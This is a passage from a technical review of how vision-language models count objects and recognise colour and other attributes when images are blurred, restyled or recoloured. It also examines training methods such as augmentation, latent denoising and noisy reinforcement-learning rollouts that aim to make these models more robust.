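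The same thing happened with spatial relations in *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which compared seven models at several stages of processing. A probe on the encoder of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 identified the relation between two objects 50.5% of the time, but the model's own answers were right 74.0% of the time. The evidence must have passed through the encoder, because a language model without the picture scored no better than chance on these questions. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses the information, but their probe used the average of all the encoder's vectors, which can easily hide where things are.

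### Measuring corruption stage by stage

None of these counting experiments used blurred pictures. On the Go boards, every stone was sharp and filled exactly one token. Blur would spread each stone into its neighbours' tokens, so the marks that the probe detected might no longer be separate, and the model could well lose a count that it keeps on a clean board.

Chandhok and colleagues measured the effect of corruption at successive stages of the model, but only for object recognition. They added noise, blur or snow to photographs from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, and asked the model which object was in the centre. They also trained probes on the output of the encoder and of the projector, and compared the probes' accuracy with that of the model's written answers. The table shows per cent accuracy on the original photographs before the arrow and average accuracy over seven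 corruptions after it.

| Model | Encoder | Projector | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 97.3 → 89.7 | 96.6 → 88.2 | 94.1 → 87.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 89.3 | 90.2 → 87.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 → 95.3 | 98.6 → 95.9 | 70.0 → 69.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 → 95.2 | 99.0 → 95.4 | 38.0 → 38.2 |

If corruption mainly disrupted the readout, the encoder's accuracy would hold steady and the gap between encoder and answer would widen. The drop in the answers can be split accordingly:

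drop in answers = drop at the encoder + growth of the gap

For LLaVA-NeXT, this gives 6.8 = 7.6 − 0.8, and for LLaVA-1.5 it gives 2.8 = 6.0 − 3.2. The gap shrank in all four models. Corruption therefore caused the loss at the encoder or before it, and the language models added none on average.

Chandhok and colleagues note that the answers seem more robust than the encoder, but attribute this to information that didn't reach the answer even on clean photographs. That is plausible for InstructBLIP and BLIP-2, which already gave many wrong answers on clean photographs, so there were fewer correct answers for blurring to change.

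Even if probe accuracy drops at the encoder, the information may still be there. If the researchers trained the probes only on clean photographs, corruption may have changed the form of the information without removing it. Training probes on corrupted photographs would show how much was lost.

For counting, Chandhok and colleagues used only clean drawings with one to four objects. A probe on LLaVA-NeXT's encoder was right 94.4% of the time and one on its projector 95.7%, but the model's answers were right 81.2% of the time, so the loss occurred in the language model. To check that the probes weren't learning the task themselves, the researchers trained them with randomly shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to chance or below. But no probe, however powerful, can predict random labels for new pictures, so this check can't rule out that the probes learned the task.

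Chandhok and colleagues' probe on the language model's output was also no more accurate than the model's written counts (81.2% for both), whereas Alghisi and colleagues' probe on the final vector was nearly perfect. The two groups used different models and pictures. Chandhok and colleagues also averaged the vectors of all output tokens, and this average may mainly reflect the answer the model had chosen.

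Where a model loses information may also differ by task. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover the positions of points on a chart perfectly from the encoders of three models, but always less accurately from their language models.

The counting results on clean images suggest a failure in readout, while the recognition results on corrupted images suggest damage at the encoder. Both problems could affect counting on blurred images. Blur probably removes more of the evidence needed for counting than for recognition, because it can merge two dogs into one shape that is still clearly a dog.

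### An experiment for blurred counting

Copying internal states from a run on the clean picture into a run on the blurred one can show where the count goes wrong. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which the researchers gave a model pure noise instead of a picture and inserted the text tokens' states from a run on the original. The model recovered the correct answer, so the text tokens must have carried enough visual information on their own.

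The parts of a vector that matter most for writing a clean answer are evidently not always the ones that repair a damaged answer when transplanted. In *Readout ≠ Recovery*, Juanico (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B on locating objects, covering the object in the picture and then restoring part of the model's final vector from the clean run. Restoring the 250 values that contributed most to writing the coordinates was not enough to restore the location. Restoring the top 500 worked better than restoring a random 500, but when the cover hid only part of the object, restoring the top 1,000 worked worse than restoring a random 1,000.

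Transplants can show at which stage clean information would rescue the answer. They can't show whether the blurred picture's own tokens still contained the count, because the transplant brings in evidence from the clean picture. To decide between lost evidence and failed readout, an experiment has to work with what is left after the blur:

1. Draw scenes with one to nine objects of varying size, blur them, and use only strengths at which people can still count correctly. The number is then still in the picture.
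2. Train new probes on the visual tokens of blurred pictures, and test them on arrangements and shapes absent from their training.
3. Keep the encoder and projector fixed, retrain the language model on blurred pictures, and test it on the same new scenes. Retrain a second copy on clean pictures, since practice in counting may help by itself.
4. Push the model's state towards the count that the probe estimates from the blurred picture, not the true count. Push towards other numbers as a control.

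| Test on blurred pictures | If the evidence is lost | If the readout fails |
|---|---|---|
| New probe on the visual tokens | Stays well below its clean accuracy | Comes close to its clean accuracy |
| Language model retrained on blur | Gains little over the clean-trained copy | Recovers most of the drop |
| Push towards the probe's estimate | Rarely corrects the answer | Often corrects the answer |

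Readout will probably fail under mild blur, and the evidence will probably disappear as the blur gets stronger. If the probe fails but the retrained language model succeeds, the retraining result should carry more weight, because PaliGemma 2's encoder also held a count that a linear probe could not find.

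## Recognising colour and other attributes after an image is changed

A question about colour or shape can involve three different tasks, although it looks simpler than a counting question. Suppose a picture shows a red cube beside a blue ball.

- **Detection:** is anything in the picture red?
- **Binding:** is the red thing the cube or the ball?
- **Comparison:** which of the two is darker?

A model can detect red without knowing which object is red. If the cube and the ball swap colours, the picture still contains red, blue, a cube and a ball. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define the difference exactly. Let F list the features present in a picture, O the objects present (each a combination of features), and Z the vectors that a model computes from the picture. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. Then

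binding information = I(O; Z)

binding information beyond the features = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

If the only possible pictures are a red cube with a blue ball and a blue cube with a red ball, F is the same for both. If both pictures are also equally likely, O contains exactly one bit of information. A model that records only "red, blue, cube, ball" captures none of that information.

### Colour questions in ColorBench

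*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on colour. Of its 1,448 items, 955 are multiple-choice questions in ten tasks, and the other 493 test whether answers stay the same when a picture's colours change. The researchers collected most of the pictures by hand and generated some with a program. For comparison, three people each answered 50 questions per task. The table gives accuracy in per cent on six tasks.

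| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object's colour, or a colour that is absent | 76.3 | 80.3 | 84.2 | 92.0 |
| Find the object with a given colour | 80.5 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 90.1 |
| Compare colours | 66.3 | 70.3 | 82.2 | 79.8 |
| Count the objects of a given colour | 29.1 | 34.9 | 45.6 | 81.3 |
| Count the different colours | 30.4 | 33.3 | 46.1 | 62.0 |
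| Read a number or letters formed by coloured dots | 58.6 | 49.6 | 63.1 | 94.0 |

Newer models have since replaced all three. o3 was about as good as people at finding an object by its colour and at comparing colours. It did much worse than people at counting objects of one colour and at grouping dots of similar colour into a shape. The 8-point gap between o3 and people in naming colours is about as large as the margin of error on that task's 76 questions.

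The tasks don't separate detection from binding, because the same score covers both "Which colour is absent?", which requires only detection, and "What colour is the cube?", which requires binding if there are other objects. GPT-4o's scores should also be treated with some caution, because Liang and colleagues used its answers, together with human judgement, to decide which items to discard.

The researchers then repeated the questions with greyscale pictures. A model that relies on colour should do much worse, and on most tasks the models did. But about half of them improved when they had to count colours or read the dots. Liang and colleagues suggest that colour may matter less for those tasks. A simpler explanation is that many models were guessing. Most of the open models scored below 30% on both tasks, where each question had three to six options, so they had little accuracy to lose.

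### Recolouring that leaves the answer alone

For the 493 stability items, Liang and colleagues changed only the hue, which is a colour's angle on the colour wheel. Red is at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°, so a shift of 180° turns the red cube cyan and the blue ball yellow. They shifted the hue by 90°, 180° or 270° in the whole picture, in the object in the question, or in the largest region unrelated to the question. This gives up to nine altered versions of each picture. By design, no answer depends on colour, so the correct answer stays the same in every version.

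A model gets credit for an item only if it answers correctly for the original image and every altered version. InternVL2.5-78B did so for 86.2% of the items, Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 74.4%, Gemini 2.0 Flash for 70.7% and GPT-4o for 46.2%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score to 69.9%.

All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates small error rates, so GPT-4o's low score may not reflect extreme sensitivity to colour. If its errors were independent, an accuracy of 92.6% per picture would produce this score, since 0.926¹⁰ ≈ 0.46. At the other extreme, GPT-4o might have failed on the same 54% of items in every version, in which case the recolouring did no harm. The score alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. Liang and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes models more robust to colour changes, but reasoning may just have improved the answers to the original pictures.

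These items test whether a model can ignore an irrelevant change of colour. The same method could also test whether it can name the new colour, if a tester shifted only the cube's hue by 180° and asked for the colour of each object. The correct answers would be "cyan" for the cube and "blue" for the ball. A model that answered "cyan" for the ball would have detected the new colour but attached it to the wrong object.

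### Photographs in the style of Van Gogh

The Multimodal DecodingTrust test used an image editor to restyle photographs but kept the official answers the same, even for questions about colour. On the 40 attribute questions about photographs restyled to look like Van Gogh paintings, GPT-4V's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 47.5% and InternVL2's from 70.0% to 27.5%. The average for all seven tested models fell from 71.8% to 43.6%.

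Xu and colleagues selected questions that surrogate models had failed, so the surrogates' results before selection are a better guide. The table gives the average drop on attribute questions in percentage points.

| Transformation | Surrogates, all questions | Tested models, selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 8.3 | 28.2 |
| Zoom blur | 4.8 | 21.4 |
| Pixelation | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| Oil painting | 2.7 | 6.8 |
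| Watercolour | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.4 | 7.9 |

Noise had almost no effect on the surrogates. Its random grain roughly averages out over a surface, so a red cube still looks red. But noise also had a fairly mild effect on the other tasks, so this result alone isn't enough to conclude that the new colours caused the Van Gogh drop.

Zoom blur is a better comparison. Over all four tasks, it lowered the surrogates' scores more than the Van Gogh style did (6.0 points against 4.3), but it lowered them less on attribute questions. The Van Gogh style must therefore be especially harmful to performance on attribute questions, probably because it gives objects new colours and surfaces, whereas blur mostly smears the existing ones.

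If so, part of the drop comes from marking models wrong when they correctly name an object's new colour. Suppose that restyling makes the official answer false for a share c of the questions. Any model that describes the new pictures accurately then loses about a share c of its correct answers. Under restyling, the three surrogates lost 19%, 18% and 17% of their correct answers, although their original accuracies ranged from 25% to 58%. Under zoom blur, the losses varied much more, at 5%, 9% and 16%.

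False official answers would produce similar losses like these, and if they caused all of them, c would be a little under one in five. The evidence is weak, however, because InstructBLIP's 18% comes from a fall from 100 correct answers to 82, which is too few to rule out coincidence. The true share is probably lower, since some of the lost answers must be real misreadings.

Among the selected questions, the share could be higher. CogVLM still gave the official answer for 25 of the 40 Van Gogh pictures. If it took those answers from the pictures, at most 15 official answers had become false. That could explain all of GPT-4V's net loss of 14 questions, but not InternVL2's loss of 17. InternVL2 therefore probably made at least some real errors, while GPT-4V's drop could be mostly error or mostly outdated answers. The limit of 15 is uncertain because CogVLM may have given some typical colours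 without relying on the picture.

A program could do much of this checking. COCO supplies an outline for each object, and the restyled objects stay roughly in place, so the program could compare the average colour inside each outline before and after restyling. A person would then need to check only the objects whose colour had changed.

### Comparing two objects

MMBench, one of the two question sets in *VLM-RobustBench*, has a category for comparing attributes, such as the colours or sizes of two objects. Accuracy in this category fell by an average of 5.26 points, which was the second-largest drop after image style and about twice the average drop over all MMBench questions. Attribute recognition, a separate category, was not among the five with the largest drops.

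Comparing two colours is probably more fragile than identifying one, partly because it requires two correct readings, much as the counting questions in Multimodal DecodingTrust required three correct numbers. If accuracy for a single colour falls from 95% to 90%, the chance of getting two independent readings right falls from about 90% to 81%. The real effect is likely to be smaller, because a model can misread a colour and still choose the darker object.

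Some of the drop may again come from alterations that change the correct answer. Shifting the hue of the whole picture keeps two matching objects alike but can reverse which of two objects looks darker. A 180° shift turns a bright blue ball yellow, which looks far lighter even though the shift leaves the brightness value unchanged. Converting the picture to greyscale can make a red cube and a blue ball the same grey. The published drops for each category combine all the alterations, so they don't show how much each of these effects contributes.

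The category is also small. MMBench has 20 categories, and *VLM-RobustBench* scored about 850 questions, or roughly 43 per category. There is reasonable evidence that comparison is among the more fragile abilities, but its exact rank means little because the five worst categories are within 0.8 points of each other.

### The right colour on the wrong object

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) used a search task from psychology to separate detecting a feature from binding, which means linking features to the same object. In one version, models had to say whether a green circle was present among 4 to 50 red circles. Detecting any green was enough, and GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were always right. In the other version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Green and the shape L were present whether or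 not the target was, so the models had to find both in the same object. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew.

Campbell and colleagues attribute the difference between the easier and harder versions to binding. Poor resolution could also explain it, because only the harder version requires a model to tell small Ls from small Ts in a crowded picture. The same pattern appeared with spheres and cubes, whose shapes differ more, which makes poor resolution a less likely explanation. Asking a model to find a green L among green Ts would test that explanation directly.

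In a second experiment, models listed every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. The researchers counted "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, adding a red ball to a scene with a red cube and a blue ball creates a triplet, and a model might then report a blue cube that isn't there. Models made more errors on scenes with more triplets. However, the researchers measured error as the number of edits needed to correct the model's list, which also counts missing objects and misread colours.

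GPT-4V listed all the objects' features correctly in 85% of trials when two or more pairs of objects appeared in one image, and in every trial when each pair had its own image. This improvement fits the binding explanation, because a model is less likely to mix up objects in different images, though a separate image may also give each object more visual tokens.

Campbell and colleagues' counting results fit less well with the idea that models attach colours to the wrong objects. Models counted worst when all the objects had the same colour and shape, even though there were no different colours to mix up. The researchers explain this by interference between similar objects, which is a broader idea, and the two problems may have different causes.

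### Where the binding information is

According to *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026), a typical vision-language model has no component designed for binding, so the language model's attention layers, which learned from text, have to do it. This would explain why a model fails to bind even when the encoder has preserved all the necessary information.

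Vision encoders seem to preserve most of the information about which attribute belongs to which object. Huang and colleagues trained probes on several encoders and found almost all of this binding information in the full set of patch vectors, but less than half in the single vector that summarises the image. A better probe might recover more from the summary vector.

CLIP compares captions with the summary vector alone, while most vision-language models use the patch vectors. CLIP can often match "a red car" by detecting red and a car separately, a shortcut that *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) calls "bag-of-words" behaviour. The language model in a system such as LLaVA has much better evidence because it receives the patch vectors.

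Models appear to use an object's position to tie its features together. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that models keep track of objects through spatial indices, which are internal markers of an object's place that don't depend on what the object is. The model links "red" and "cube", for example, because both belong to the object on the left. They traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found that the vision encoder is the main source of this spatial information and spreads it over many tokens, including background tokens. Strengthening this information corrected errors about the positions of objects in COCO photographs. A weak spatial signal from the encoder can therefore contribute to binding errors even if a probe can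 still read it.

### Which errors binding can explain

These experiments suggest which alterations should cause binding errors, although they were not designed to test altered images. Blur, warping and coarse pixelation disturb the link between a feature and its location, so they should make a model more likely to attribute the ball's colour to the cube. Hue shifts and greyscale do not move any objects, so most of the errors they cause should have other explanations. The table shows some possible answers to "What colour is the cube?" for altered versions of the picture.

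| Alteration | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | blue | The model gave the cube the ball's colour |
| Zoom blur | purple | The two colours mixed in the pixels |
| Restyling that paints the cube green | green | The model is right and the official answer is outdated |
| Greyscale | red | The model guessed, and the scorer marks it correct |
| Noise | orange | The model misread the colour |

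The answers in the table, except the greyscale one, are all scored as errors, so a tester has to read the model's answers to tell the causes apart. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts a wrong answer as misbinding if it matches the attribute of another object of the same class in the picture, such as the shirt colour of the next person in a group. If the answer matches none of those objects, it is a different kind of error.

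The rule needs a correction for chance, because a model that picks at random among the seven wrong colours in a list of eight will name the neighbouring object's colour one time in seven. A better test would apply the same blur to pictures of a cube alone and of a cube beside a blue ball. Errors on the lone cube can't come from binding, so a larger drop in accuracy with the ball present, together with more answers of "blue", would be good evidence that blur disrupts binding.

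Binding failures are therefore a plausible cause of some errors on blurred photographs and of some failed comparisons. They are a poor explanation for the extra errors on attribute questions after Van Gogh restyling, because restyling changes the attributes themselves. The same is true of colour inversion.

### Shape, texture and material

There is much less evidence on attributes other than colour. The attribute questions in Multimodal DecodingTrust also cover shape, material and emotion, but the published scores combine them. Some of the drop on Van Gogh-style images may come from these questions. People recognise wood by its grain and metal by its shine, and brushstrokes can cover both, so a restyled picture of a wooden table may no longer show that the table is wooden. Facial expressions are likely to become harder to recognise too, because they depend on small details around the eyes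 and mouth.

Models should still recognise shape after most colour changes, except where colour alone defines the shape, as in ColorBench's dot patterns. Recognition of texture and material should be more sensitive to blur, which removes fine detail long before it hides an outline. Veikherman and colleagues probed for material and shape only on ordinary photographs, so their results don't show how much information about either remains after blurring or restyling.

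Testers can rarely change a material in a photograph without changing the object. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling* points out that the evidence for an attribute often occupies the same part of the image as the evidence for the object. Computer-generated scenes avoid this problem. A tester could render the same red cube in wood, metal and rubber, apply the same blur to each version, and ask separately about its colour, shape and material. The correct answers would be certain, and any difference in how far accuracy dropped on the three questions would reflect the attribute rather than the choice of photographs.

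## Training on augmented images

Developers can try to prevent errors on altered images by training the model on such images, a method known as augmentation. A developer might make blurred, darker and slightly tilted copies of the photograph of four apples and train the model to answer "four" for each. Developers hope that with a wider range of training images, fewer images in real use will be unfamiliar to the model, and that it will learn which changes do not affect the answer.

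### Averaging over altered copies

Ordinary training makes −log p(a | x, q) small on average, where a is the correct answer to question q about image x. Augmentation replaces x with a randomly altered copy T(x):

L_aug = average over examples and alterations of −log p(a | T(x), q)

A variant also penalises disagreement between the original and the copy:

L_total = L_aug + λ × average of D(p(· | x, q), p(· | T(x), q))

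D measures how far apart the two sets of answer probabilities are, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty discourages unstable answers like those Wani and colleagues found when they shifted pictures sideways.

*VisMoDAI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of corruption robustness close to the first formula: a model's accuracy averaged over corruptions, each weighted by how often it occurs in the real world. Augmentation therefore optimizes roughly this average if the training mix resembles real use. However, developers seldom know the real mix, and a good average can hide one corruption that causes most of the errors. Adversarial training instead uses the worst small change to each image.

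### Copies that teach wrong answers

Both formulas assume that the alterations are label-preserving. If they aren't, the model learns errors, and some alterations do much more harm than others.

Mirror flips can make position impossible to learn. Suppose a training set has 50 photographs with a cup on the left and 50 with a cup on the right, and a developer mirrors half of each group without changing the answers. Of the 50 pictures that now show the cup on the left, 25 are labeled "left" and 25 are labeled "right", so the model can do no better than guess.

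Random hue shifts have a different effect on questions about colour, where they strengthen the model's language prior. If a banana can appear in any hue but the answer is always "yellow", the hue carries no information about the answer, so the model does best by ignoring it and naming the object's usual colour.

Cropping harms counting less when images contain few objects. Suppose photographs of three and four apples are equally common, and cropping removes one apple from a fifth of the four-apple photographs. One in six pictures with three visible apples is then labeled "four", but "three" is still the best answer. With 20 apples, most crops would remove a few, and the model could learn to give a number higher than the visible count.

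The penalty for disagreement doesn't solve this problem, because it pushes the model to give the same answer for a picture and its mirror image, which is wrong when the answer depends on left and right. A model can also avoid the penalty completely by ignoring the image. It is better to correct the answers to match the altered image, as testers can do for flips. For crops, a program needs the outlines of the objects to recount what remains.

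### Adding noise to the visual tokens

Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, leave the training images unaltered and damage the visual tokens instead. For LLaVA-1.5 with a CLIP encoder, which produces 576 tokens per image, each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder and projector turn the image into visual tokens as usual. The encoder stays fixed throughout.
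2. The encoder's attention supplies a rough measure of how important each part of the picture is.
3. The program adds noise to 57 tokens, mostly important ones, and replaces 11 others, mostly unimportant ones, with a placeholder.
4. The language model processes the damaged tokens together with the question and learns to write the correct answer.
5. A small extra network takes the language model's internal vectors at the damaged positions, halfway through its layers, and tries to reconstruct the encoder's original vectors.

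The noise is mild. A token z becomes (1 − τ)z + τε, where ε is random noise and τ is at most 0.15. The training loss has four parts:

L = L_language + 0.10 L_reconstruction + 0.025 L_relations + 0.025 L_contrast

The reconstruction loss compares each recovered vector with its original. The relations loss preserves the pattern of similarities between parts of the picture. The contrast loss makes each recovered vector resemble its own original more than its neighbours' originals. After training, developers remove the noise and the extra network, so the model runs at its usual speed.

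This method largely avoids making the training answers wrong, because it doesn't crop, flip or recolour the image. Damaging a few tokens could hide a small object, but most of the evidence remains.

Parikh and colleagues trained three models with and without latent denoising, then tested them on images with noise, blur, weather effects and digital effects such as compression. The table gives the average accuracy of both versions of each model at the highest severity, across the ten question sets with percentage scores.

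| Images | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with SigLIP | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52.5 → 53.4 | 52.8 → 55.2 | 75.9 → 77.7 |
| Noise | 45.9 → 48.2 | 45.1 → 47.8 | 49.1 → 52.0 |
| Blur | 43.8 → 46.0 | 42.9 → 45.5 | 49.2 → 51.9 |
| Weather | 48.3 → 50.8 | 47.9 → 50.6 | 66.3 → 69.5 |
| Digital | 47.2 → 49.5 | 46.8 → 49.2 | 59.3 → 62.5 |

Scores rose in every row, but much of the gain is a general improvement. The SigLIP model gained 2.4 points on clean images and 2.4 to 2.8 on corrupted ones, so its drop from clean to corrupted images hardly changed. On TextVQA, its drop under noise grew from 13.7 to 15.5 points. The CLIP model's average drops shrank by 1.3 to 1.6 points. Qwen lost 26.7 points to blur without latent denoising and 25.8 with it. The drops for the CLIP and Qwen models are smaller on average, as Parikh and colleagues report, but most of Qwen's drop remains.

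The benefits also depend on which tokens are damaged and how much noise is used. In a version of the experiment that used less compute, a model trained with randomly chosen damaged tokens did worse on clean images than a model trained without the method on 13 of 17 scores. Other noise levels also did worse than the chosen ones. If the researchers chose their settings using the same question sets they reported results on, the published gains are probably somewhat too high.

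### Reinforcement learning with noisy images

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *NoisyRollout*, had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write twelve answers to each of about 2,100 geometry problems, six from the clean diagram and six from a copy with Gaussian noise. A correct answer in the required format earned a reward of 1, and any other answer earned 0. The training then compared each reward r_i with the rest of the group:

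A_i = (r_i − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model gives 12 answers, and four from the clean diagram are right but only one from the noisy diagram is. The mean reward is 5/12, so A_i is about 1.2 for a right answer and −0.8 for a wrong one. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely given the clean diagram, even for answers that came from the noisy one. If noise led the model to misread an angle, it learns not to misread that angle in the clean diagram. The noise fades during training because keeping it at full strength made training unstable.

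The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last two columns compare reinforcement learning with and without noisy images.

| Test | Before training | Clean images only | Clean and noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K (same source as the training problems) | 39.4 | 51.4 | 54.9 |
| MathVerse | 46.2 | 50.8 | 53.2 |
| MathVision | 25.0 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| MathVista | 67.5 | 70.5 | 72.6 |
| WeMath | 63.1 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
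| HallusionBench | 64.6 | 69.8 | 72.1 |

Liu and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds for the data. Training on noisy images raised the average over the last five tests by 1.2 to 2.0 points, and the table shows the run with the largest gain. The HallusionBench result is less impressive than it looks, because the original model already scored 71.2% when it answered directly instead of reasoning first.

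The researchers call the last five tests "out-of-domain" because they come from different datasets than the training problems. But their images are unaltered, so higher scores indicate better reasoning and perception on ordinary images, not robustness to noise.

Liu and colleagues also tried a method closer to ordinary augmentation, training the model on each answer together with the image that had produced it, clean or noisy. This did not meaningfully improve on training with clean images. The benefit of *NoisyRollout* therefore seems to come from the greater variety of answers rather than from training on noisy images.

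Crops and rotations made the training collapse. The researchers say these changes removed essential information, so the answers earned no reward. This explanation is convincing for crops, but a rotated image can still show the whole diagram. The model may have been unable to read rotated diagrams, and so had no successful answers to learn from. Training also collapsed when the noise was too strong.

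### Adding captions to the training text

In *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026) changed the text of the training examples instead of the images. They had a larger model caption the images and added the captions to 25% or 50% of the examples. Because a caption repeats information from the image, they expected models to learn to use one source when the other was unclear.

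They tested five small models on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, after adding three kinds of noise to the pictures at five strengths. The table gives the average relative drop in per cent, followed by the approximate accuracy on noisy pictures in brackets. A negative drop means noise raised the score.

| Model | No captions | 25% with captions | 50% with captions |
|---|---|---|---|
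| SmolVLM, 256 million parameters | 5.0 (28.3) | 1.8 (31.1) | 2.7 (30.3) |
| SmolVLM, 500 million | 5.2 (30.1) | 4.9 (29.8) | 9.1 (26.3) |
| SmolVLM, 2.2 billion | 4.6 (37.9) | 4.9 (37.7) | 2.0 (38.9) |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 4 billion | 0.1 (33.3) | −5.1 (30.1) | −0.3 (35.9) |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 8 billion | 3.0 (36.1) | 2.4 (36.8) | 2.8 (37.2) |

Captions reduced the relative drop in eight of the ten comparisons but raised accuracy on noisy pictures in only six. The relative drop can shrink because accuracy on clean pictures falls. For example, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with captions in 25% of its examples had the smallest relative drop in the table, but its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 33.3% to 28.6%. It was also less accurate on noisy pictures than the same model trained without captions.

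Training with captions also made some models more sensitive to garbled questions. For the same 4-billion-parameter model, the relative drop in performance from random character errors grew from 53.5% to 65.7%. Ryan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since a model's performance drops more when text is damaged if the model relies more on text. But the two smallest models handled garbled questions better after this training.

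The researchers' main result is a 38.3% reduction in "visual induced" errors on HallusionBench, averaged over the three SmolVLM models. Many of those errors were replaced by errors of other types, so the three models' total errors fell by about 6%, from 2,181 without captions to 2,046 with captions in half of the examples.

Other scores varied widely. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TextVQA was 43.0% without captions, 27.2% with captions in 25% of the examples, and 42.6% with captions in 50%. If results can vary this much between similar training runs, differences of one or two points on noisy pictures may well be due to chance.

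### Distortions unlike those in training

Many augmentation studies train and test on the same distortions. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP-2 to describe photographs with artificial snow added, then tested it on 1,000 others with the same snow. They wanted to know whether a few well-chosen training images would be enough. The table gives scores on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

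| Training images with snow | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| None | 1.042 |
| 4,000 | 1.080 |
| 132, chosen at random | 1.078 |
| 132, chosen from a group with similar errors | 1.081 |

The 132 chosen images worked as well as 4,000, but 132 random ones worked nearly as well. The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on clean photographs. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning the style of the reference captions, which would need only a few examples.

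*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a wider mix of eight corruption types at five strengths. It trains the model on pairs of clean and corrupted images, choosing the corruption at random so that the model doesn't adapt to just one type. The test corruptions come from the same eight types, so the test doesn't measure how the model handles other types.

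Earlier work on image classifiers gives reason to doubt that such gains carry over to new corruptions. Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured the similarity between augmentations and corruptions and found that classifiers did better on corruptions that resembled the augmentations used in training. Several popular augmentations that had improved results on ImageNet-C helped much less on new corruptions chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C.

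Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, found a similar pattern in models that plan a car's path from camera images. They trained a planner on equal shares of clean, blurred and darkened images and kept the vision-language model that supplied its input fixed. The planner's average score drop on blurred and darkened images fell from 2.20 points to 0.38 on a scale of 0 to 100, with no loss on clean images.

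The researchers then tested motion blur, heavy JPEG compression and Gaussian noise, three corruptions they had left out of training. In the training run for which they report this comparison, the average drop shrank by 0.61 points, almost entirely because of motion blur. The drop under motion blur must therefore have shrunk by nearly 1.8 points. Training on one kind of blur helped with another kind but hardly helped with compression or noise.

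Fu and colleagues later trained a larger vision-language model together with the planner on the same kinds of altered images. Compared with the best earlier model, its performance drop was 72% smaller on the corruptions used in training and 33% smaller on the three others. They report that a wider range of augmentations protected against more corruptions. Standard reinforcement learning after training on augmented images removed some of the robustness.

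These results are from driving, where a planner may need less visual detail than a model that counts apples. They are still more informative about transfer than tests that reuse the training corruptions.

Latent denoising seems to be an exception, because it improved scores about equally for noise, blur, weather and digital effects without using any of them in training. If its random noise had mainly taught the models to cope with noisy images, the gains should have been largest for those images. But the method only slightly reduced the drops in score. Training on a particular distortion can remove most of the damage that distortion causes, as in the driving experiment, but there is little evidence of an equally large benefit for unfamiliar distortions.

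### Advice from the Multimodal DecodingTrust researchers

Xu and colleagues, who built the Multimodal DecodingTrust test, recommend training on more varied styles and tasks and letting models answer "I don't know". The results above support more varied training, since training on a narrow set of alterations mostly helps with those same alterations. An experiment by Kempf and colleagues also supports it, since adding other styles to CLIP's training improved its recognition of sketches.

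Restyled training images need careful checking because restyling can change an image so that its original answer is no longer correct. Training on such images would teach the errors that augmentation should prevent. Paintings and drawings with their own labels avoid this risk.

None of these training studies gives separate results for counting and attribute recognition on altered images, so there is less evidence about which tasks to include. Parikh and colleagues report a combined score for MME, a test that covers existence, number and position, among other things. On clean images, latent denoising lowered this score slightly for two of the three models. They suggest that such coarse questions benefit less from finer visual detail, but the combined score doesn't show whether counting got worse. Wang and colleagues sort caption content into categories including colour, number and size, but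 compare their fine-tuned models only on overall caption quality.

A useful experiment would train one copy of a model on counting questions about blurred images and another on colour questions about blurred images, then test both copies on both tasks. It would also need a copy trained on the same questions with clean images, because retraining only the output layer improves counting on clean drawings. A higher score on blurred images could therefore come from the extra training on counting rather than from the blur.

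Letting a model answer "I don't know" conflicts with penalizing it for giving different answers to copies of the same image. The penalty pushes the model to give the same answer for a clean photograph and a severely blurred one, but its answer should change to "I don't know" once the apples are too blurred to count. A developer could apply the penalty only to mild alterations and use "I don't know" as the correct answer when people can no longer count the apples.

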